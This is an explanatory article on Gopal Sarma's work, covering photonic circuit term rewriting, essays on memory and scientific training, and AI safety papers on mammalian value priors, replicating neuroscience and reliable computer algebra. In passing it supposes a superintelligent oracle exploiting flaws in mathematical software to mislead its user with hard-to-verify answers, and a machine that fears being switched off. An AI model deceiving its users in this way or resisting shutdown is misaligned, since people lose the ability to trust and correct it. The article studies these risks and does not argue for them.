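# Gopal Sarma: career, OpenWorm work and writing on AI safety

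## Training, career and the route to AI safety

Gopal P. Sarma is a scientist who has published on quantum optics, the history of science, the simulation of a microscopic worm and, from 2016 on, AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Sarma wrote most of the AI safety papers at Emory University's School of Medicine in Atlanta, usually with the computer scientist Nick Hay and later also with the psychologist Adam Safron. The papers propose ideas rather than report experiments, and they draw on the neuroscience of animal emotion, the reliability of mathematical software, and simulated organisms. Sarma was also first author of a 2018 overview of OpenWorm, an open project to simulate the nematode *C. elegans* in software.

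There is very little biography to go on. Nearly all the evidence about the career sits in bylines, email addresses and acknowledgements.

### Physics at Stanford

The earliest of that evidence comes from Stanford University, where Sarma worked on quantum photonic circuits with the physicist Hideo Mabuchi. These circuits carry signals as light, through waveguides, between components governed by quantum mechanics. Mabuchi's group had already designed circuits that store quantum information and correct its errors without outside control, but the designs assumed that no light was lost in the waveguides, as some always is in practice. Adding these losses to the equations by hand would have been very tedious, so in *Transformation of quantum photonic circuit models by term rewriting*, Sarma, Hamerly and colleagues (2012) used a program to add them.

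Term rewriting is computing by replacement. A program applies a list of rules, each with a pattern on the left and a substitute on the right, to an expression until no rule fits. For example, if the only rule is that x + 0 becomes x, the expression (7 + 0) + 0 becomes 7 + 0, then 7.

The same trick works on a circuit. A netlist is a plain-text list of a circuit's parts and wiring. One line might connect the output of component Q1 to the input of component Q2. To model a leaky waveguide between them, the program declares a new component L, which loses some of the light, and replaces that line with two that connect Q1 to L and L to Q2. Repeating this for every connection models leaks throughout the circuit.

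Further rewriting turns the netlist into an algebraic expression and reduces it to three quantities: a matrix for how inputs scatter into outputs, a list of operators for how the components couple to the light, and an energy operator. Where one component feeds another, the rule multiplies their scattering matrices. Losses have to be added before any of these steps, as the group showed with a beam splitter (a partly reflecting mirror). A single splitter can be equivalent to a compound device with several parts, so that both reduce to the same three quantities, but only the compound device has internal connections that can leak. It is therefore impossible to tell from the reduced form alone which circuit it came from or where to add the losses.

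The group ran the procedure on two error-correcting designs, one using three quantum bits and the other nine. As expected, the stored information decayed faster in simulation as the loss went up. More usefully, the group found that loss produced new kinds of error that the codes did not correct, including one in the larger circuit that affected three quantum bits at once. The group said the nine-bit analysis would have been impractical without the automation. They did the symbolic work in Mathematica, a computer algebra system, which is software that manipulates mathematical expressions in symbolic form. One of Sarma's later AI safety papers is about whether such software can be trusted.

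Sarma's position at Stanford is less clear. All five authors gave the Edward L. Ginzton Laboratory as their address. The acknowledgements mention graduate fellowships for two of them, Ryan Hamerly and Dmitri Pavlichin, but not Sarma's status.

### Memory, Leibniz and the scientific generalist

By July 2013 Sarma was using a Stanford alumni email address, which suggests a Stanford degree but doesn't show which one. The address appears on *The Art of Memory and the Growth of the Scientific Method* (2013), a long essay Sarma wrote on a subject far from photonics. Greek and Roman orators memorised speeches by placing vivid images around an imagined building. Sarma argued that by the 17th century European thinkers had turned this technique into a general way of organising knowledge, and that this was the origin of the "method" in "scientific method".

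The historical material, much of it from the historians Frances Yates and Paolo Rossi, supports a link, since Bacon and Descartes knew the memory literature. Sarma's stronger claim, that the scientific method would probably not have taken root without the memory arts, needs more evidence, because both men could have read that literature and got their best ideas elsewhere.

The part of the essay closest to the later work concerns Gottfried Leibniz, who hoped to build an encyclopedia of all knowledge, assign a symbol to every concept, and resolve disagreements with the resulting "universal calculus". Sarma admired the ambition but doubted that it would have worked, asking whether a complete list of facts about frogs, each with its own symbol, would ever yield a "calculus of frogs". Sarma left open the question of why mathematics keeps building new layers of abstraction while a system of memorable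 symbols does not. In a follow-up that September, *Reconsidering Written Language* (2013), Sarma imagined a society that had resisted writing and kept its knowledge in trained memories, citing modern memory competitions (2,660 digits memorised in an hour) as evidence that such a society was at least conceivable.

Sarma's next essay, *Should We Train Scientific Generalists?* (2014), began with the worry that if every researcher knows only one narrow field, nobody can judge whether science as a whole is using its talent well. Sarma thought mining databases of papers would help, but somebody would still have to come up with the hypotheses to test. Large collaborations also need people who can talk to several kinds of specialist.

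The proposal was for a new graduate programme about as long as the combined MD/PhD that some physicians take. Students would complete an ordinary PhD but pass qualifying examinations, which American doctoral students take before starting full-time research, in about five subjects instead of one. The four extra examinations would take six to eight months each, or two to three years in total. For each extra subject, students would attend the department's seminars, perhaps join a research group's meetings, and possibly write a historical essay with a faculty mentor. For example, a mathematician who had studied economics might write about the contributions of Fisher Black, a pioneer of mathematical finance, to macroeconomics.

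Examinations suit the programme because they already exist, cover the basic vocabulary of a field, and spare a university the fight over a new curriculum. Sarma anticipated the objection that passing a test does not make anyone a mature researcher, and replied that the programme was meant to produce people who can understand specialists and connect them, rather than specialists in five fields. That is a fair reply, but Sarma also conceded that universities already produced more PhDs than there were faculty jobs, so a longer and harder PhD might be difficult to sell. One fallback was an open certificate for anyone, enrolled or not, who could pass a qualifying examination, and another was a postdoctoral programme that rotated people through several laboratories. The essay has no data on whether broadly trained scientists do better work, and Sarma expected a good deal of trial and error.

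The byline of the generalists essay reads "Gopal P. Sarma, PhD", of Emory's School of Medicine. This is the strongest evidence that Sarma has a doctorate, but it gives neither the field nor the university. Physics at Stanford is the natural guess, but no thesis record or CV has turned up to confirm it. The evidence for a move from Stanford to Emory is stronger, because Sarma thanked the same two people, Aaswath Raman and Doug Bemis, in both the generalists essay and the July 2013 essay, which has a Stanford address.

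### Emory and after

Sarma's AI safety papers of 2016 and 2017 still give an Emory address. *OpenWorm*, the 2018 overview of the project by Sarma, Lee and colleagues, also lists Emory first among its affiliations, and the project's website names Sarma among its senior contributors. Sarma's role at the medical school is unclear. The address would fit a medical student, a postdoctoral researcher or a member of staff. The MD/PhD comparison in the generalists essay is weak evidence that Sarma was studying medicine, and a limited search found no record of an MD.

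The AI safety papers are easy to tie to one person. A short paper from 2017 includes Sarma's ORCID, a permanent identification number for researchers. The same number appears at the top of the entry for Gopal P. Sarma in an online index of computer scientists. That entry lists at least 12 papers between 2015 and 2020, including some on AI safety.

Sarma's career after 2020 is less clear. A Gopal Sarma, who may be the same person, is fifth of 29 authors on a study by Khurshid, Reeder and colleagues (2022), *Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias*. The team assembled the records of 520,868 patients who received regular primary care in a Massachusetts hospital network, and used a language model to recover missing heights, weights and blood pressures from doctors' notes. The share of patients with all of these measurements rose from 54.9% to 68.8%. The authors' institutions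 include Massachusetts General Hospital and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The Sarma named on the medical study is probably the same person, though the evidence is limited. Rankless' *Gopal Sarma*, a profile that draws on the OpenAlex database of research papers, credits a single author with 19 papers and lists both Mabuchi from the Stanford work and Christopher Reeder from the medical study as co-authors. However, automated profiles can merge two people who share a name. The index entry with the ORCID does not include the medical study, but an index of computer scientists could easily leave out a medical paper. The missing middle initial is weak evidence against a match, since Sarma left it out of the photonics paper too. An ORCID record or a CV that listed the medical study would confirm the match.

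The study, published in April 2022, is the latest dated item in the record. The same limited search found no reliable evidence of a later position, though Sarma may have held one. Other physicians named Sarma work on AI, so a matching surname and a medical topic are not enough to attribute later work to Gopal Sarma.

### Value alignment, superintelligence and how Sarma got there

Superintelligence is one of two terms that run through all of Sarma's AI safety writing. It means a hypothetical AI system whose abilities far exceed those of humans. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) uses a very demanding definition, under which a superintelligence surpasses the sum total of human abilities, emotional as well as cognitive. Such a system would have to write poetry, craft public policy and read people's feelings as well as prove theorems.

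Value alignment is the problem of giving an AI system goals that are compatible with human values. Intelligence does not supply those goals, because more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. Sarma and Hay borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A household robot with the job of preparing meals works out, correctly, that the family pet is nutritious, and cooks it. It does this because its designers failed to give it any idea of why people keep pets, not out of malice. Superintelligence makes such mistakes more dangerous, since a more capable system is better at carrying out whatever goal it has.

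Sarma took up both ideas alone in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017). A hard takeoff is a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days; a soft takeoff takes months or years. Sarma argued that if the designers have got value alignment right, a hard takeoff should be *less* disruptive than a soft one, because a smarter system will act with more information and more skill. Most people picture a hard takeoff as the more violent of the two, but he pointed out that the term describes how fast the AI gets smarter, not how fast the world changes.

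Sarma grants that a soft takeoff may give humans time to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. Nobody would know for certain beforehand that a design had no flaws, so the slower route still looks safer.

The second half of the note concerns coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should work out what humanity would collectively want after long reflection. Sarma argued that whether an AI can satisfy everybody depends partly on how much it has to hand out. Two people who each want an apple may well be in conflict if there is only one, but not if there are two. People therefore need not agree on everything for the outcome to suit them all. This seems right for goods like apples, but it works less well for people who want others to live a certain way, because no quantity of extra goods will satisfy both them and the neighbours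 who refuse.

Sarma does not seem to have published a first-person account of the move from a photonics laboratory to AI safety, so any explanation is inference. One plausible link is the interest in connecting fields expressed in the generalists essay. In 2014 Sarma wanted scientists who could carry ideas between fields; two years later Sarma and Hay said they wrote *Mammalian Value Systems* to bring together scholars who might not know of each other's research. Leibniz's plan to put all human thought into symbols is also distantly related to the question of how to write human values into a machine, though that connection may be clearer in hindsight than it was to Sarma.

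A simpler explanation is that Sarma came to AI safety through Hay, who in 2016 was at the Computer Science Division of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell was also at Berkeley, and the paper relies on his principles for machines that learn human values by watching what people choose. Alternatively, Sarma may have gone looking for a computer scientist after reading Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the paper quotes at length. The dates fit either explanation. Later joint papers give Hay's address as Vicarious, a Californian AI company.

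The acknowledgements show that Sarma had contacts in the field from the start. Sarma and Hay thanked two AI safety researchers, Owain Evans and Daniel Dewey, for comments on their manuscript. They also cited Evans's research on inferring the preferences of inconsistent people. In the 2017 note, Sarma thanked Eric Drexler and Anders Sandberg, who had both written about the long-term future of technology, for their comments.

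Adam Safron, a psychologist at Northwestern University, is the first person named in the 2016 acknowledgements. By 2017 he was Sarma's co-author on a paper about how reliable the neuroscience behind the mammalian proposal was.

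## Mammalian values as a starting point for learning human values

Sarma and Hay posted *Mammalian Value Systems* online in July 2016, and the computing journal *Informatica* published it in 2017. It is about what a machine should assume about human values before observing any humans. Sarma and Hay proposed that the machine start with the emotions and drives that humans share with other mammals, which they called mammalian values, and learn the rest by observing people.

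### Why a machine would have to learn values

Sarma and Hay started from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, with the caveat that a system's goal affects which abilities it needs. Software that picks out a family's best photographs, for example, will use computer vision rather than computer algebra. Intelligence still doesn't guarantee humane goals, so someone has to supply them.

Sarma and Hay distinguished anthropomorphic bias from anthropomorphic design. The bias is the assumption that any AI system will behave in humanlike ways, usually villainous ones, as in films about robots that enslave humanity. Anthropomorphic design means deliberately building an AI system that shares features with the human mind. Someone can reject the bias and still favour the design. If AI systems will not be humanlike by default, there is more reason to build in the humanlike features that matter, and Sarma and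 Hay thought value alignment might require this.

It is hard to give an AI its goals as a written list, because human values are complicated and often contradict each other, and any list will probably have gaps. A household robot might cook the family pet because its designers left out a rule that most people would never think to state. That rule is also surprisingly hard to state exactly. Sarma and Hay pointed out that some animals on a farm may be both companions and food.

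They therefore followed Russell's proposal that a machine should start out uncertain about human values and learn about them from people's choices. One technique for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Bayesian versions compare the candidates with this rule, where R is a candidate reward function and B is the behaviour:

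P(R | B) ∝ P(B | R) × P(R)

The first term on the right is how likely the behaviour would be if R were what the person wanted. The second is the prior, or how plausible R seemed before any evidence. The prior matters a good deal because the same behaviour usually fits many reward functions. For example, a family that feeds a dog expensive meat may love the dog or may be fattening it to eat.

Sarma and Hay argued that a system with a better prior would need fewer examples. If it acts in the world while it learns, it would also have less time to do harm through ignorance. They added that a good prior might make some safety methods practical that would otherwise need too much computation.

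### How much a prior helps, and how much it can hurt

The paper has no numbers, so the following illustration is not the authors' own. Suppose the robot is weighing two hypotheses, "the pet is a companion" and "the pet is food", and needs odds of at least 99 to 1 in favour of "companion" before it permanently rules out using the animal as food. Each observation, such as the family letting the animal sleep on a bed, is three times as likely if the pet is a companion as if it is food, so each one multiplies the odds by three.

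| Starting odds that the pet is a companion | Observations needed | Odds reached |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | 243 to 1 |
| 19 to 1 in favour | 2 | 171 to 1 |
| 19 to 1 against | 7 | about 115 to 1 |

The good prior saves three observations, while the wrong one requires two more than having no opinion. The more confident the wrong prior is, the more observations the robot needs. If it began at 9,999 to 1 against "companion", it would need 13. If the prior gave "companion" no chance, no amount of evidence would help. So it matters a lot whether mammalian values are the right starting point.

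### What mammals share

Sarma and Hay divided human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. An AI system would start with mammalian values and use its own cognition in place of human cognition. It could learn much of the culture by observation, as a child learns customs about food without living through the history behind them.

The mammalian part comes from affective neuroscience, the study of emotions through the brain systems that produce them. Jaak Panksepp, a pioneer of the field, and Lucy Biven listed seven such systems:

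- SEEKING: exploration, including the search for food and shelter
- RAGE: attack on a specific threat
- FEAR: freezing at first, then often flight
- LUST: courtship and reproduction
- CARE: tenderness, especially towards offspring
- PANIC/GRIEF: the pain of separation, which pushes animals towards company
- PLAY: the games and mock fights through which young animals bond and learn

The evidence is partly behavioural and partly anatomical. Humans and other mammals look after their young, defend territory and suffer from separation in similar ways. The systems also sit mostly below the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that is so large in humans. FEAR, for example, involves parts of the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray, all of which other mammals have too. Sarma and Hay concluded that an AI system's starting goals might be much simpler than the variety of human customs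 suggests.

The pet is a good test of this. The prior is useful because a robot that expects people to have CARE and PANIC/GRIEF systems has reason to suspect that a family may be attached to an animal in the house and would suffer if it died. But mammals also eat other mammals, and a family may love a dog and eat a pig with the same brain circuits. The prior suggests that people form attachments, while culture and the family's own history determine what they become attached to. In the paper's main example, then, much of what the robot needs to know about human values is missing from the mammalian prior.

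A later version of the scheme, in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (Sarma, Safron and Hay, 2018), narrows the gap by adding a layer for reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way. The paper, which also proposed joining this work to animal simulation, gives family membership, storytelling and gift giving as examples. Keeping a pet might fit there too, but the prior becomes less mammalian as it includes more of this layer.

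Sarma and Hay also hoped that a shared core would make human conflicts easier to resolve. They took an example from negotiation theory, in which one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first mainly wants spice and the second mainly wants noodles, Thai food will suit them both. A very capable system might find similar solutions to conflicts that look hopeless to humans. But a shared drive can also cause conflict, as when two dogs fight over a bone because both want it.

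### Checking the neuroscience

If a wrong prior can be worse than none, the science behind the prior needs checking. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), Sarma, Hay and Safron proposed a systematic effort to identify and replicate the key findings on human values. Sarma and colleagues published a revised version in 2018 in the workshop proceedings of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference.

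They were writing during the "reproducibility crisis", when scientists in several fields were finding that they could not reproduce many published results. The worry was justified, as a later project that tested claims from across the social and behavioural sciences replicated them for only about half of the papers.

Nobody can recheck everything, so the three authors wanted to begin with "linchpin results", findings that would greatly increase confidence in a whole body of research if they held up. The idea comes from an earlier paper by Sarma alone, *Doing Things Twice (Or Differently)* (2017), which compared such results to keystone species, on which the rest of an ecosystem depends. In medicine, for example, a fraudulent or badly run study can end up as the basis for treatment guidelines.

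Sarma considered several ways to find linchpins. Laboratories could agree to repeat each other's experiments before publication. Funders could ask grant applicants to list the earlier results their proposals rely on, or they could poll scientists, although some scientists might use the poll to attack a rival's work. Sarma thought text mining was the most neglected method. Software would analyse the citations and terminology of tens of thousands of papers and narrow them down to perhaps a hundred, from which experts would choose. This requires access to the papers, so Sarma also used it as an argument for open-access publishing.

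The proposal on human values picks one research agenda and looks for the claims it depends on most. It also uses a distinction Sarma had drawn between replication, which means repeating a study, and validation, which is broader. Sometimes a different experiment would be a better check, and a theoretical claim may only need closer scrutiny. For example, the SAFECOMP paper by Sarma and colleagues cites a study of how the brain responds when people watch others being caressed at different speeds. Another laboratory could repeat that study, but no single experiment could replicate the claim that mammals have seven basic emotional systems, because that claim is an interpretation of decades of research.

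For such disputes, Sarma and colleagues suggested workshops, special issues of journals and repeated rounds of discussion among experts. One model was the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

By late 2018, Sarma and colleagues had created a project on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share plans and data, and were collecting suggestions for studies to check. A limited search found neither the project page nor any results. The effort may never have got past planning, though the group may have done work it didn't publish.

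The most serious scientific objection comes from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose book *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) Sarma and colleagues cite in the SAFECOMP paper. Barrett argues that the brain largely constructs emotions by interpreting signals from the body using learned concepts, many of them from the surrounding culture, and has no ready-made circuit for each emotion. A racing heart might become fear in one setting and excitement in another. If Barrett is right, "fear" and "rage" are partly human categories that Panksepp read into other animals, and a prior with seven fixed drives has the wrong structure.

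I don't need a theory of feelings to predict that a parent will protect a child, and neither does a machine.

A weaker version of the proposal could therefore still hold if humans and other mammals reliably avoid injury, seek company and look after their young. Joseph LeDoux and Daniel Pine, whom Sarma and colleagues also cite, distinguish the brain circuits that control defensive reactions from those behind the conscious feeling of fear. A prior about the reactions could be correct even if the feelings vary. But it would contain fairly little, and a machine would soon learn most of that anyway.

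### Describing drives or installing them

Sarma and Hay do not make it entirely clear whether a mammalian prior is a belief about people or a set of drives that motivate the machine itself. As a belief, it would lead the machine to expect humans to get angry, frightened and attached. They mostly describe it this way, as a first guess about the values that the machine is trying to infer. But they also imagine a system built around "a core mammalian goal structure", which sounds much more like motivation.

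The difference between modelling an emotion and having it matters most for RAGE and FEAR. A good model of people has to include anger, but a machine that itself got angry or feared being switched off would be dangerous. It would also break the first of Russell's principles, endorsed by the paper, that a machine has "no innate desire to protect itself".

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest working out what the brain rewards and building only the useful parts into AI, leaving out those behind aggression and power-seeking. They point out that humans wage war and favour their own group, so a direct copy of the brain would have those flaws too.

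They also describe a similar plan by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a small "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. Engineers would work out which of these drives underlie human social and moral instincts, edit them, and install them in AI systems. This seems more promising than copying all seven systems, but the engineers would need some standard other than mammalian values for choosing CARE over RAGE, because mammalian values include both.

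*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) offers a reason to install drives in AI systems: without alignment at the level of motivation, people could not be confident that a system values anything. A system can predict human values accurately and still be indifferent to them.

Even a well-chosen drive may be too weak to do much. The simulated agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) score each possible action with this formula:

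G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

Roughly, G measures how badly an action is likely to turn out, for the agent itself or for its partner, and λ is the weight the agent gives to its partner's outcome. The agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Agents with a low λ mostly failed to cooperate, even with cooperative partners. This is only a toy game, but it shows a gap in the mammalian proposal, which lists drives but not their strengths. A machine with a weak CARE drive might behave much like one without it.

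### Tests, language models and later work

Sarma and Hay ran no experiments, but in a footnote they suggested applying inverse reinforcement learning to videos of humans and other mammals and comparing the inferred goals. Researchers could then extend the comparison to non-mammals or to people from different cultures. If the proposal is right, the goals inferred for humans should presumably be more similar to a dog's than to a lizard's.

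That would test whether the drives are shared, but not whether they help a machine learn. To test whether they help, someone would have to train one system with a mammalian prior and another without it, then count how many examples each needed and how many harmful mistakes each made. Neither test would be easy. Mineault and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning has been limited to small problems, and that human rewards change with hunger, age and social setting.

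Sarma and Hay imagined an AI system with a mammalian core that would refine its picture of human values by analysing the entire digitised record of human literature, cinema and world events. Developers have since trained language models on vast amounts of text without such a core. These models can explain that families don't usually eat their pets. They can also describe which animals people keep as pets in different countries, which no list of mammalian drives could supply. This weakens the case for using a mammalian prior to reduce the number of examples a system needs, because a language model has already been trained on an enormous number before it takes its first action. However, a system that can describe human values may still not act on them.

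Some recent work on machine values uses language models directly. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a language model scores how far an agent's plans serve human values, such as security and benevolence, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. To check the scores, 13 people compared pairs of behaviours by different agents.

Researchers also still use inverse reinforcement learning. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with functions that measure how well each option serves a value. For a traveller who values efficiency, the measure could be the negative of the trip's duration. The method then builds each agent's value system from these measures. This resembles the common core with individual differences that Sarma and Hay wanted, but the core is not based on mammalian values.

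Some writers on AI safety still appeal to evolution. They propose to define human values as the preferences and moral intuitions that evolution gave people, and to have AI systems fill in the details through evolutionary psychology. Critics reply that evolution also gave people ambition and tribal loyalty, which pose much the same problem as RAGE. Mineault and colleagues discuss another option, a training curriculum with stages modelled on evolution. They hope AI systems trained this way would cooperate with humans as reliably as domesticated animals do.

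Few papers seem to have taken up the mammalian proposal itself. The fullest discussion found in a limited search is also by Mineault and colleagues, who present the three-part division as a possible route to human-compatible values that avoids copying human biases. They recommend comparing ancient drives across mammal species, which is close to what Sarma and Hay had in mind. *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022) pursues a related idea with simulated agents whose internal signalling imitates that of mammalian nervous systems. Other citations are less substantial. In *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) cite Sarma and Hay once, for the general point that AI safety draws on cognitive and social science, before describing a commercial chatbot service's content filters and conversation logs.

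## Making mathematical software trustworthy enough for AI

Even an AI system with good goals could do harm if its calculations were wrong. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (*Informatica*, 2017), Sarma and Hay argued that advanced AI will probably rely on mathematical software, which has known flaws. They argued that fixing these flaws is safety work students could start right away.

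### Two meanings of "oracle"

In AI safety, an Oracle AI is a superintelligent system that only answers questions. It could still do harm by manipulating its users, so researchers have proposed ways to contain it, such as limiting it to yes-or-no answers.

The second, much more modest meaning is a domain-specific oracle, a component that a larger AI system queries about one subject. A math oracle answers mathematical questions. Sarma and Hay considered existing computer algebra systems to be primitive math oracles, and most of the paper is about these systems.

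They saw two dangers in a flawed math oracle. An early error could accidentally spread through a long chain of calculations and end up in, for example, an engineering design. Or a superintelligence might exploit the flaws to mislead its user with answers that are hard to verify. The first danger seems more plausible. The paper has no example of the second, and a superintelligence that wanted to deceive someone would presumably have easier ways to do it than exploiting bugs in mathematical software.

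### How good software gets wrong answers

A computer algebra system such as Mathematica, which Sarma had used on photonic circuits, combines in a single program many algorithms that do not always treat an expression in the same way.

One example is the integral of x^n. The system returns

x^(n+1) / (n+1)

which is right for every n except −1, where it means dividing by zero. The correct answer there is ln x. Someone who sets n = −1 *before* integrating gets ln x, while someone who integrates first and then sets n = −1 gets nonsense. Specialists call this the specialization problem.

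In another example, a system solves an equation and gives x = 1 as a solution, although the expression in the equation is undefined there. A simple equation with this problem is

(x − 1)^2 / (x − 1) = 0

At x = 1 the left side is 0/0. But if the system simplifies the fraction to x − 1 before solving, x = 1 looks like a valid solution. Simplifying and solving are each reasonable steps, and the error comes from combining them.

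Theorem provers have the opposite strengths. A prover such as Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms by formal rules, so its results are very reliable. However, writing a proof this way is often harder than writing it on paper. In 2017, engineers used this method mostly for critical software and computer chips, where a mistake could mean an expensive recall. Provers were also rather weak at simplifying expressions.

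### A proof that uses both

Sarma and Hay illustrated the benefits of combining the two with a 1998 proof that n^5 ≤ 5^n for every whole number n ≥ 5. The proof uses Isabelle and the computer algebra system Maple. It works by induction, first proving the claim for n = 5 and then showing that if it holds for some number x, it also holds for x + 1.

1. Isabelle proves the starting case, 5^5 ≤ 5^5, which is true because the two sides are equal.
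2. Isabelle assumes that x ≥ 5 and x^5 ≤ 5^x. It now has to prove that (x+1)^5 ≤ 5^(x+1).
3. Maple expands the left side to x^5 + 5x^4 + 10x^3 + 10x^2 + 5x + 1.
4. Maple rewrites the right side as 5 × 5^x.
5. Isabelle finishes the proof with its rules for inequalities, using Maple again to compare particular numbers.

The last step is easy to do by hand. By assumption, 5 × 5^x is at least 5x^5, so it is enough to show that the expanded left side is at most 5x^5. Since x is at least 5, each of 5x^4, 10x^3, 10x^2 and (5x + 1) is at most x^5. Adding the remaining x^5 term gives a total of at most 5x^5.

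Maple could not set up the induction, and Isabelle handled the algebra poorly, so the proof used both. Unless Isabelle also checks Maple's part, the proof is only as reliable as that part.

### How far to trust the algebra

Sarma and Hay listed four ways to join the two kinds of system, using a classification from Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover* (2007). The table lists them from most to least trust required in the algebra system.

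| Method | Examples | What the prover has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build the prover on top of the algebra system | Analytica, Theorema | Everything the algebra system does |
| Give both systems a common language | OpenMath, MathML | The answers, though the systems can at least agree on notation |
| Build a bridge between two particular systems | Isabelle and Maple, Lean and Mathematica | Anything from every answer to none, depending on what the prover checks |
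| Build the algebra system inside the prover | HOLCAS | Nothing beyond the prover itself |

HOLCAS, Kaliszyk and Wiedijk's prototype, proves every simplification it makes. This approach is the safest but takes the most work, because existing algebra systems took hundreds of person-years to build and someone would have to redo much of that. Sarma and Hay therefore suggested searching public code for the most widely used algorithms, then estimating how long it would take to build certified versions. Sarma's search for "linchpin results" in science follows the same logic.

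A fifth option may be to prove that an existing algebra system is correct. Tim Daly, who works on the algebra system Axiom, read the paper and replied on the project's mailing list in *Your Article on Robust Computer Algebra and Theorem Proving* (2018). He wrote that Axiom's strict types and its basis in group theory made it much more suitable for this than other systems.

For proofs that rely on unchecked computer algebra, Sarma and Hay proposed rough confidence levels. Experts would list the known weaknesses of each algorithm, and a library of formal proofs would flag and rate every step that used computer algebra. A result would get a higher rating if two independently built systems agreed on it, and a lower one if the algebra came early in the calculation. They compared this to unit testing, in which programmers run many small checks that prove very little about their software but catch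 a lot of mistakes.

This would take few resources and probably help against accidents, though the rule about early steps is questionable. If a proof needs all its steps, a false step invalidates it wherever it occurs. An early error does more damage mainly when many other results depend on it.

The ratings would be much less useful against an AI system that was looking for flaws. Even if an algorithm is right on 99.9% of the problems that people normally give it, the AI can choose problems from the other 0.1%. So checking the algebra addresses the more alarming of the paper's two dangers, but confidence levels do not really address it.

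Sarma and Hay called some of these projects "shovel-ready". They thought an undergraduate could catalogue the core algorithms or study how computer algebra had changed physics, while a PhD student might design a combined system whose proofs a separate program could check. They did not claim that such projects would cover all of AI safety.

### The 2017 expectations in 2026

Sarma and Hay considered whether the question-answering systems of the day would make better oracles to study. IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, originally used language techniques that predated the advances in deep learning. Wolfram Alpha relied on a large store of curated data. Sarma and Hay thought these systems were too different to analyse together, and doubted they would last long enough to become parts of a superintelligence. They expected algebra systems and provers to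 remain useful for several decades.

They were right about provers and right to doubt that Watson's design would last, but they did not foresee that language-based systems would learn to do research mathematics.

A good example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values always stay between 0 and 1. Roughly, it says that if a polynomial's value varies a fair amount, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it, and the size of that influence depends on the polynomial's degree, not on the number of variables. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs, except perhaps on a small fraction of inputs.

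An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence ran a research system built on a non-public Anthropic model, which completed a proof on the third day of its run. The theorem prover Lean accepted the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

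Sarma and Hay imagined almost the reverse, a general AI system that would send its mathematics to a specialised component and get answers back. Here the language model produced the mathematics, and the specialised component checked it. The check still addresses one of their main worries, that an AI system might give answers too difficult for people to verify, because people can trust the checked proof without trusting the model.

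They recommended connecting the Wolfram Language, which Mathematica uses, to Coq or a prover from the HOL family, and mentioned Lean as a more modern alternative.

### Joining Lean to computer algebra

The newest bridge in the 2017 paper came from Lewis's *An Extensible Ad Hoc Interface between Lean and Mathematica* (2017). This bridge could verify some of Mathematica's results inside Lean. Several recent projects use the same approach, in which the algebra system does the hard part and returns a certificate, extra information that makes the answer easy to check.

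For example, suppose that 2x = 0 and 3y = 0, and the goal is to prove that (x + y)^4 = 0. Ballard, Leykin and colleagues, in *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean*, send this problem to the algebra system Macaulay2, which returns the multipliers in the following equation:

(x + y)^4 = (½x^3 + 2x^2y + 3xy^2 + 2y^3) × 2x + (⅓y^3) × 3y

Finding the multipliers takes some work, but checking them only takes multiplication and addition. Since 2x and 3y are both zero, the right side is zero. If Macaulay2 had made a mistake, the two sides would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

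Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4*, do something similar with the algebra systems SageMath and SymPy, because they found the full computation impractical in Lean for realistic problems. They hope eventually to do the algebra in Lean without the outside systems.

Certificates have limits. Sarma and Hay pointed out that checking a proof often takes much less effort than finding it, but in one of Ballard and colleagues' examples, checking was the bottleneck. Macaulay2 finished in a few seconds, but the largest polynomial it returned had 16,024 terms, and Lean could not prove the final equality. Ballard and colleagues also had no example yet of a problem that their main tool could solve and Lean's built-in automation could not.

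Some answers come with no certificate. *DSLean* (Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool that turns Macaulay2's answers into fully checked proofs and another that uses SageMath to solve differential equations. SageMath gives only the solution, and Lean still lacks much of the theory needed to verify it. The second tool therefore adds an axiom that SageMath is correct and notifies the user that it has done so.

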